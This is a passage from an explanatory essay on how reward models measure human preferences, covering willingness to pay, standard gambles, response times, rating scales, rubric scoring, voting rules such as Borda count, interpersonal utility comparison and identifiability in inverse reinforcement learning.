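| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked as the labeller ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

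Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided which pairs differed in substance and which in style. We would expect this pattern if the sums moved effort from style to substance. But both models ranked pairs barely better than chance overall, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures.

### Money as a unit

Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on willingness to pay finds the best policy, given enough data. The proof assumes that value is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as good as one worth $1. This is reasonable for small sums but fails for large ones, because losing a dollar matters more when a person has fewer left. Suppose a person has $100 to spend, and the value of money to them is the logarithm of what remains. Paying $5 reduces that value by ln(100/95), or about 0.051, and paying $50 reduces it by ln 2, or about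 0.693. Paying ten times as much therefore causes a loss 13.5 times as great. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) studies a related measure, the payment a person would accept to switch to the other option, and likewise finds that the measure's robustness depends on how the value of money curves.

The labellers also never had to pay the sums they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a finding from experimental economics that the sums people state and the sums they pay usually don't differ much. Exaggerating every sum by a third would only change the unit, but it would do harm if labellers exaggerated more for some prompts than for others, for instance by stating large sums for medical safety because they wouldn't have to pay them. It is also unclear what a labeller is pricing when the answer would help a stranger. The theorem is about the developer's preferences, and the labellers' sums are a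 proxy for them.

To make the labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's sums by that person's standard deviation. They justify this by the uniqueness theorem, but the theorem allows only one factor for the whole reward function, not one per labeller. Each pair in the training data had a single labeller. Suppose one labeller got pairs worth $10 and $100, and another got pairs worth 10 cents and $1. After the division, the two sets of labels would look the same and would no longer share a common unit. Random assignment of many pairs makes such an imbalance unlikely, but we still couldn't tell whether one labeller cares more than another.

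Whitfill and Slocum also collected labels that don't use money, by giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking for other values relative to it. They kept both kinds of label in the dataset.

### A standard gamble

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery questions, which need no money, as another way to measure strength of preference. The usual form is the standard gamble, which finds a break-even point in the same way as the weighted coins of expected utility theory.

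Take the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice, in answers to two different prompts. Give a value of 0 to leaving both as they are, and 1 to correcting only the medical advice. We offer the person a choice between a sure correction of the spelling and some chance of a correction to the medical advice, with nothing corrected otherwise. At a chance of 1 in 100, they take the gamble. At 1 in 1,000, they take the sure correction. Suppose they are indifferent at 1 in 500. The value of correcting the spelling is then

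(1/500) × 1 + (499/500) × 0 = 0.002

so correcting the medical advice is worth 500 times as much. A choice rate near 100% for each pair could never have told us this.

A second gamble can check the result. Suppose the same method gives a clearer recipe layout a value of 0.01. A 20% chance of the clearer layout should then be exactly as good as a guaranteed spelling correction, since 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. If the person needs a 50% chance to consider the two equally good, the numbers are not an interval scale of their preferences.

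Many people would probably fail such checks. The Allais choices suggest that people often give extra weight to certainty, and few have a clear sense of the difference between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000. The values also depend on a person's attitude to risk, because a cautious person will choose a sure outcome over a fairly good chance of something much better. This dependence would be a fault in a measure of how much people like things, but it matters less for training, because a policy is itself a lottery over responses.

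### How long people take to choose

Asking people about gambles takes time, but a website can record how long each choice takes without asking anything extra. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person's leaning varies randomly but drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary.

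*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at ½ and −½ and sets the rate of drift equal to the difference in reward. This gives the same choice rates as the Bradley–Terry model, but the decision times add information. If we count each choice as ½ or −½, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals the difference in reward. People would choose the better response more than 99.9% of the time whether the difference was 8 or 16, so their choices would hardly distinguish the two. But their average decision time would be half as long for a difference of 16.

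*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that, on benchmarks of preferences between images, methods based on this model clearly beat methods that use only choices. Response times are harder to use for text, because annotators spend much of the time reading. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues therefore make a weaker assumption, that faster choices show stronger preferences only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. Their method ranks the comparisons in each group by speed and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking along with the choices.

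A ranking of the differences between responses contains more information than a ranking of the responses themselves. If we can tell which of two differences is larger, we can look for a chain of equal steps between responses and count the steps, much as we counted copies of a short rod. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable conditions, a ranking of differences fixes an interval scale.

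In simulations, their method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators, response times didn't help. Annotators also had to rate strength and justify their choices, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear improved the score on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair worked best, improving the score by 3.0 points. But agreement is another form of choice rate, so it can't distinguish the spelling error from the medical one.

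A quick choice shows that a difference was easy to see, which doesn't make it important. Response times might even make a misspelled word look like a more serious error than a wrong dose, because a reader can spot the misspelling in a second but may need minutes of careful reading to notice the dose.

### Ratings on a numbered scale

The simplest way to measure strength of preference is to ask someone to rate each response from 0 to 10. A careful rater's scores are certainly ordinal, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. The numbers printed on the scale also affect the answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the ends were the same. People seemed to take the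 negative numbers to mean the opposite of the quality rather than its absence.

Language models, which developers increasingly use as raters, have the same problem. Jo and colleagues had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in their number of points and in whether they included negative numbers or allowed fractions. After the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average. When they divided the range into low, middle and high, the same kind of change moved about 20% of texts into a different category. For toxicity, it moved 29% to 40% of texts. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference.

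Some of this movement comes from rounding. On a three-point scale, whole-number scores can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 after conversion, so rounding evenly spread scores moves them by 0.125 on average. That is close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues found when they switched between fractions and whole numbers. But on a 21-point scale, rounding should move scores by only about 0.013, and they moved by 0.078.

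Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six models to rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three scales. They measured agreement between the scales with a coefficient that equals 1 when the converted scores are identical. The coefficient averaged about 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for answers to open-ended questions, where the weakest model had a coefficient of 0.48. The 0.74 average is the relevant figure for reward models, because they usually have to score the quality of open-ended answers.

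Neither study directly tests whether the ratings form an interval scale. If a model's 0-to-100 scores were always a fifth higher than its 0-to-5 scores after both were converted to the same range, both studies would count this as disagreement, though the difference is as harmless as a change of unit. A better test would plot one set of ratings against the other. A straight line would support an interval scale, while a curve would show that at least one of the scales has unequal steps.

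Developers can also avoid assuming that the steps between labels are equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" as ordered categories and estimates from the data how large a difference in reward separates them. Its predictions were within one category of the human label about 85% of the time. The estimated boundaries still depend on a model of the noise in people's judgments, as the Bradley–Terry scores do.

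### Adding up a rubric

A rubric lists separate criteria for judging a response, such as "states the correct dose" and "uses plain language". A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the response earns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones. Suppose a safe dose is worth five points, and five criteria about tone and layout are worth one point each. An answer that gives a dangerous dose but meets all five minor criteria scores 5 out of 10, the same as an answer that gives a safe dose and meets none of them.

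Adding points only makes sense if a point is worth the same on every criterion and the value of meeting one criterion doesn't depend on the others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) notes that a simple sum ignores such dependencies. For instance, a clear explanation of a diagnosis is worth little if the diagnosis is wrong.

Even if the developer chooses perfect weights, the judge's scores may change how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score for how confident they are that a response meets it. It defines a criterion's *gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If the gain is 30 for one criterion and 10 for another, the first counts three times as much in the total, even with equal weights. For one small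 judge, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gains by rescaling each criterion, using the correct verdicts to calculate the gains, but this made the rankings worse. The share of groups of responses in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling divides each criterion's scores by its gain, so random errors end up larger on criteria with small gains. An error of 3 points becomes 0.1 when divided by a gain of 30, but 0.6 when divided by a gain of 5. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the shares to 77.2% and 16.1%. In these tests, the right order was based on how many criteria each response met, which assumes that all criteria are equally valuable.

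Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, drop the sum and borrow a method from educational testing. They treat criteria like exam questions, each with a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that a response of quality z meets a criterion is

P = F(a(z − b))

where F is the cumulative normal curve. A criterion with high discrimination separates good responses from bad ones sharply. The method finds the quality z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, and uses it as the reward. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. In training, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with adding up points, averaged over four datasets, though with only one training run for each method.

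This gives the criteria a common unit, but the unit measures how much each criterion reveals about quality, which Yazdani and colleagues distinguish from how much it should count. Their method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. Suppose one criterion is that a response must not recommend a lethal dose. If nearly every response meets it, and the rare failures are otherwise well written, the criterion will have low discrimination and little effect on the reward, though it may be the most important one in the rubric.

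### Checking one instrument against another

Each of these instruments could justify some type of scale, but only if people's answers pass a test that could have failed.

| Instrument | Scale it could justify | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Interval, with one unit for all prompts | If A over B is worth $2 and B over C is worth $3, A over C is worth $5 |
| Standard gamble | Interval, with one unit for all prompts | Values from one set of gambles predict the break-even odds in others |
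| Response time | A ranking of differences for one annotator, or interval if the drift-diffusion model holds | People would pay more for the responses they chose faster |
| Rating | Ordinal, or interval if the steps are equal | Ratings in two formats fall on a straight line, and gambles confirm that the steps are equal |
| Rubric total | Interval, if every point is worth the same | People are indifferent between any two ways of gaining a point |

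*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare ratings with willingness to pay. The researchers brought back 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four language models without knowing which was which, rated the conversations from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The bidding format sets a random price, and people buy only if it is no higher than their bid, so an honest bid is the best strategy. However, the purchases were hypothetical.

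If ratings and bids both measured the same thing on interval scales, differences in one would convert to differences in the other at a fixed rate, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can work out the rate from the average differences between the models.

| Step between models | Rating points | Dollars a week | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a model with a description of the user in its prompt to a generic model | 3.61 | 0.22 | 16 |
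| From the generic model to one trained on everyone's preferences | 4.33 | 0.33 | 13 |
| From that model to one also adapted to the individual | 1.46 | 0.10 | 15 |

The rates are close, and the differences are well within the margins of error. This is fairly good evidence that average ratings and average bids share an interval scale, at least over this small range. However, the same people gave both answers in one sitting and may have based their bids on their ratings.

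Individual answers were less consistent. A person's highest rating and highest bid went to the same model 72% of the time. Explicit judgements matched behaviour, such as which model a person spoke to first or wrote the most to, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Picking one of the four models at random would produce a match 25% of the time.

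## Can many people's judgements be put on one scale?

Pooling many people's answers can average out their errors, as it seems to have done with the ratings and bids in PRISM-X. But it can also create inconsistencies that are not in anyone's own preferences, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
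|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A | B | C |
| Tom | B | C | A |
| Priya | C | A | B |

Each person's ranking is consistent. Maya and Priya prefer A to B, Maya and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Priya prefer C to A, so the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*. Nobody has made a mistake, so asking the annotators to reconsider won't remove the cycle. Collecting more votes won't help either if a third of the population holds each ranking.

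### The sum around the cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these win rates to show why no single reward function can fit them. Bradley–Terry scores can fit the win rates exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop. The odds are 2 to 1 at each step from A to B to C and back to A, so the log odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Noise that varies between raters can also produce a nonzero sum, but it can't make the majority preferences form a cycle if everyone has the same underlying values.

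The best compromise gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison. A model that could predict each pair's win rate separately would have a loss of 0.637, about 0.057 lower.

### Lost information and disagreement

A reward model can also fit badly because it cannot distinguish some responses. Its network first turns a prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes them, and a final layer turns the embedding into a score. (Dong and colleagues also call the embedding a representation, but that word means something different in measurement theory.) Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

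Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss always splits exactly into two parts. For a pair of responses, let p be the share of choices that favour the first. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one, and let F(Δr) be the win rate that the reward model predicts. Then

excess loss = average of D(p ‖ q) + average of D(q ‖ F(Δr))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another that is zero only when they are equal. The first part, the *embedding loss*, is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The second, the *agreement cost*, is the remaining misfit between the averaged win rates and a single score.

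In their example, each response has two yes-or-no features. A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. An embedding that contains only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. People choose A over B two thirds of the time and C over B one third of the time, so the average is one half, which equal rewards fit perfectly. All of the excess of 0.057 per comparison is then embedding loss. An embedding with both features distinguishes all three responses, so it loses no information, but it also exposes the cycle in people's preferences. The excess is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

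The same thing tends to happen in larger cases. A finer embedding averages over fewer pairs, so q gets closer to p and the embedding loss can only shrink. An embedding that makes all responses look alike has q equal to one half everywhere, so no cycles appear in q. As the embedding separates more responses, the cycles reappear. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the embedding gets finer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises, though the agreement cost itself need not rise at every step.

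They tested this on synthetic data, with several types of annotator whose combined preferences contained cycles, and on three real datasets of joke ratings, rankings of sushi types, and choices between chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions to the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, and they conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal.

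This last conclusion is weaker than it looks. If a larger embedding contains everything in a smaller one, the final layer can ignore the extra dimensions, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. The agreement cost of the best reward therefore cannot grow by more than the embedding loss shrinks. If the total rises on the same data, the fitted reward wasn't the best one available. The experiments are better evidence about the source of the error than about the right size of embedding. Better embeddings remove the error due to lost information, but not the error due to disagreement, however large the model is.

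If the embedding is too limited, the learned reward can contradict a preference that everyone shares. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem showing this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose everyone ranks a 100-word answer first, a 10-word answer second and a 20-word answer third, and the reward has to be proportional to length. Favouring longer answers gets two of the three pairs right, and those pairs have the largest differences in length. Training therefore produces a reward that increases with length, so the 20-word answer gets a higher reward than the 10-word one, although everyone prefers the 10-word one.

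### The voting rule inside the reward model

When people disagree, training still ranks responses by their total wins, as long as every pair appears equally often. Ranking by wins across different people is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitted rewards rank responses exactly by Borda count, given unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

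Halpern and colleagues prove that once training has minimised the loss, the rewards rank responses in the same order as their average actual win rates. Each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would reduce the loss further. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every alternative, so its average actual win rate must also be higher.

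This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of people get different utilities from three responses. We assume for now that utilities can be compared between people.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

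Response A has more than twice the average utility of response B, and 60% of people prefer A to each of the other responses. But 90% of people prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks B first.

The Borda count records how many alternatives a response beats in each person's ranking, but not by how much. It therefore tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others dislike. This can be an advantage because it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average utility if individuals' departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every response.

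That condition fails when a few people have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority need the information to work out how to afford college. The comparisons record only that most users prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

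The ranking also depends on which alternatives people see. In the table, A has a higher Borda count than B only if C makes up less than a quarter of the responses used for comparison. Adding two paraphrases of A would put A first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this kind of unintended change is likely. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours, but developers then have to decide when two responses count as near.

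Annotators can also influence the ranking by lying. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall from 90% to 30%, and A would come first. Developers can change the winner unintentionally if, as many do, they collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted reward then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. A wins both of its contests, so it again comes first.

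A similar problem arises when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They relabelled half the data so that the model couldn't infer the instruction from the prompt. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

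They also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. When they judged each response by a score near the bottom of its distribution, one of these models preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. Predicting a distribution can therefore reveal some of the disagreement that a single score hides, even without a record of who gave which label or why.

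### Whose unit?

To average the utilities in the table, we have to assume that a utility of 10 means the same for everyone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify this assumption, because it gives each person an interval scale with its own zero and unit. Suppose Maya and Tom judge two new responses, X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's utility | 3 | 1 |
| Tom's utility | 2 | 3 |
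| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Tom's utility, multiplied by 3 | 6 | 9 |
| New total | 9 | 10 |

X has the higher total with the first set of numbers, and Y does with the second. Both sets fit all of Tom's preferences, including those between gambles, so asking him about more gambles cannot tell us which set to use. Adding a constant to Tom's utilities would not change which total is higher, because it would raise both equally. To compare totals, we therefore need a common unit for different people but not a common zero.

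Anonymous comparisons contain even less information. Suppose everyone gives one response a utility of 0, while half give another response 3 and the other half give it −1. The second response has an average utility of 1. If the halves had given it 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1. In both cases, people split evenly between the two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it gets.

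The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions, as listed in *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023). The method should produce a complete, transitive ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone ranks one option above another, so should the method. Its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's preferences should always decide the result.

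Amartya Sen's influential explanation was that rankings omit how strong people's preferences are and how one person's gains compare with another's. Nebel explains that methods using this information can meet similar conditions, but that the impossibility returns without comparisons between people. Measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately, for example with gambles, is therefore not enough to avoid it.

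### Normalising by range or by spread

One way to get a common unit is to rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule. *Range normalisation* sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, or to any other fixed pair of numbers. *Variance normalisation* gives everyone's utilities the same standard deviation, a measure of spread. Whitfill and Slocum used variance normalisation in their study of willingness to pay, dividing each labeller's sums by the standard deviation of those sums.

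These two rules can favour different responses. Suppose Maya and Tom have the following utilities for four responses, range-normalised so that each person's scale runs from 0 to 10.

| Response | Maya | Tom | Total after range normalisation | Total after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.38 |
| Q | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2.24 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

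Q wins after range normalisation, but P wins after variance normalisation. The standard deviations are about 4.2 for Maya and 5 for Tom, so variance normalisation stretches Maya's scale more than Tom's.

Range normalisation gives equal weight to the difference between each person's best and worst options, so a person who barely cares which response they get counts as much as someone whose health depends on it. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* summarises an argument by the philosopher Hausman that, if preferences have a bounded utility scale, range normalisation is the only right way to compare how well they are satisfied. Hausman also doubts that everyday comparisons of welfare are comparisons of preference satisfaction, so his argument doesn't show that range normalisation compares how much people benefit.

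Range normalisation also rewards exaggeration. The online post *Comparing Utilities* suggests that people who know how the rule works should give every option either the highest or the lowest rating. Maya, for example, could turn Q's narrow win into a three-way tie by rating Q at 0 instead of 1.

Defenders of variance normalisation argue that it gives everyone an equal say. It assumes that the typical difference between options matters equally to everyone, but that difference depends on which options are listed. If we add a copy of P to the four responses, Maya's standard deviation rises to about 4.7 and Tom's falls to about 4.9. Q then beats P by 2.25 to 2.11, although nobody's preferences have changed. Copies don't affect range normalisation, but a new option that is better or worse than all the others does.

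Giving people equal influence may be a fair way to run a vote, but it does not show that they have equal amounts at stake. Evidence about their stakes would have to come from elsewhere, such as facts about who needs the Pell Grant and what happens to students who never hear of it. Coakley argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* that comparing one person's good with another's is possible, and that the difficulty is in knowing how they compare. If so, a common scale may exist, but people's choices between responses do not reveal it.

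Researchers also rely on normalisation when they calculate how much total utility a voting rule can lose. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes two usual assumptions: either each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1, or they span the range from 0 to 1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of noisy voting, the best possible total is at most

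β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

times the total for the Borda winner, where β measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. When β is 5, the Borda winner is guaranteed about a fifth of the best total. That is a useful limit on the damage, but it is a limit on normalised utility. It says little about a person whose real stakes are a hundred times larger than everyone else's.

### An exact record of a vote

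Developers could avoid comparing people's utilities by treating the pooled score as the result of a vote. Under a Borda count, a response's score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, so the scale has no arbitrary zero or unit. Once developers specify the people, the alternatives and the voting rule, the score has a definite value, and they can estimate it as precisely as they like with a large enough sample.

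This is a good reply to the claim that pooled scores cannot be exact about anything, but the score is exact only about how a particular group would vote on a particular list under a particular rule. In the earlier example with three groups, each response wins under at least one plausible rule.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest Borda count | B |
| Most majority contests won (Copeland) | A |
| Highest average utility | A |
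| Highest utility for the worst-off person | C |

The last two rules also need utilities that we can compare between people, while the first two need only rankings. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that uses only rankings must break at least one of the conditions. The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs, because its order of A and B can depend on C. The Copeland rule can rank A, B and C equally in the Condorcet cycle, but its ranking of two responses can also depend on other responses.

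Even if a developer deliberately chooses the Borda count, the fitted reward preserves only its ordering. The gaps between rewards are not proportional to the gaps between Borda counts, so the policy with the highest average reward may not have the highest average Borda count. A developer who wants the highest average Borda count should train on the counts themselves.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes choosing between answers by an open vote. The method fits a small reward model to each of many people and selects some of these models as a jury. Each jury model ranks the candidate answers, and a published voting rule picks the winner. In a test with simulated annotators from different centuries, the choice of jury and voting rule could each change the outcome substantially. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because near-copies of an answer don't affect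 its result. Freedman also argues that an explicit rule lets people inspect and dispute a decision that is hidden in ordinary training.

A vote can produce probabilities instead of scores. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which assign each response a probability so that a response drawn from the lottery is, on average, preferred at least half the time to one drawn from any other lottery. In the cycle among Maya, Tom and Priya, each response gets a probability of one third. If one response beats every other by majority, as A does in the example with three groups, it gets a probability of 1. Training a policy towards such a lottery uses the pairwise win rates directly, so it works even when majority preferences form a cycle.

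None of these methods determines who should vote or which rule to use, and the votes do not contain the information needed to decide. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add up people's utilities, but not a way to compare their units. A Borda count of 0.6 could come from a majority who barely care and a minority who would lose their chance of going to college, or from a majority with that much at stake and a minority who barely care.

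## How far does observed behaviour determine a reward function?

People also reveal what they value by what they do. A student who takes a second job to pay for college shows how much college matters to them, which a vote between two chatbot responses can't show. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses this kind of evidence. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in that it starts with a policy, usually a person's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

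The method is attractive when people can do a task but can't say exactly what they are aiming for. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of riding a bicycle. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that researchers have used the method to understand animals and to build reward functions from demonstrations of correct behaviour.

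### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In the usual set-up, a person in state s takes an action a and moves to a new state s′. The *dynamics* of the environment are the probabilities of each new state, given s and a. Each step earns a reward r(s, a, s′). The *return* is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount, and an optimal policy has the highest average return.

A reward of 0 for everything explains any behaviour. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one we observed. Any other constant reward also explains any behaviour, provided all courses of action last equally long.

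We could rule out constant rewards by assuming that the person cares about something, but many other reward functions would remain. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for every step to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*. On a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it adds the following to the return:

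(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain after n steps. The last term is zero if the path ends in a final state with a potential of 0, and it shrinks towards zero on an endless path if γ is below 1. Every return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

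Suppose a courier starts at a shop and can either take a cold meal straight to the customer or stop at a kitchen to heat it first. Let the discount factor γ be ½, and let the potentials be 2 for the shop, 12 for the kitchen and 0 for the customer, where the path ends.

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop to customer, cold meal | 3 | ½ × 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| Shop to kitchen | 0 | ½ × 12 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
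| Kitchen to customer, hot meal | 8 | ½ × 0 − 12 = −12 | −4 |

With the original rewards, the direct route has a return of 3 and the kitchen route has 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. With the new rewards, the direct route has a return of 1 and the kitchen route has 4 + ½ × (−4) = 2. Both returns have fallen by 2, the potential of the shop, so the kitchen route is still better by 1. But anyone who read the new rewards one step at a time would think that the courier likes going to the kitchen and dislikes delivering hot meals.

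In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping and proved that any reward change beyond shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number can alter the best policy in some environment. For a language model that writes one response and stops, shaping subtracts the prompt's potential, Φ(x), from the score of every response to prompt x, so it is the same as the per-prompt constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

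### What each kind of data leaves open

How much remains unknown about the reward function depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data the same. They assumed unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the model predicts. Changes to the rewards for steps that never happen are almost always possible, and the table leaves them out.

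| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Noisy behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | None |
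| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | Multiplying by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that preserve order |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Multiplying by a positive number, and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. "Noisy" behaviour usually means *Boltzmann-rational* behaviour, in which the chance of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's average return if the person acts optimally afterwards, and β, which we assume we know, is larger for more consistent people. If β is 1, the courier takes the kitchen route 73% of the time, because its return is higher by 1. An optimal courier would take it every time, whether the advantage was 1 or 1,000. Noisy behaviour is therefore more informative than optimal behaviour, but only if the noise has the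 assumed form, as with the Bradley–Terry model.

Comparisons of fragments can determine the reward completely because some of them compare a single step with no step at all. These comparisons set the zero point of the reward, as the empty history does in the Markov Reward Theorem.

A less familiar ambiguity comes from moving reward between an action's possible results. Suppose the courier can take a rough shortcut with a 10% chance of spilling the meal. Rewards of 10 for arriving and −90 for spilling average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Rewards of −10 for arriving and 90 for spilling also average 0. The courier's choices depend only on the average, so they can't show whether the courier hopes to arrive or to spill the meal.

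None of this matters if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy behaviour always determines the correct ranking of policies in the environment where we observe it. Optimal behaviour determines the best policies but generally not the ranking of the rest. If the courier could also throw the meal away, we could never learn from watching an optimal courier whether that was worse than delivering it cold. This is a problem in practice because training often stops short of the best policy. When actions have uncertain results, noise-free comparisons can fail to identify even the best policy, for the same reason that Congressman Wright could not decide from his ranking alone.

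### Moving to a new environment

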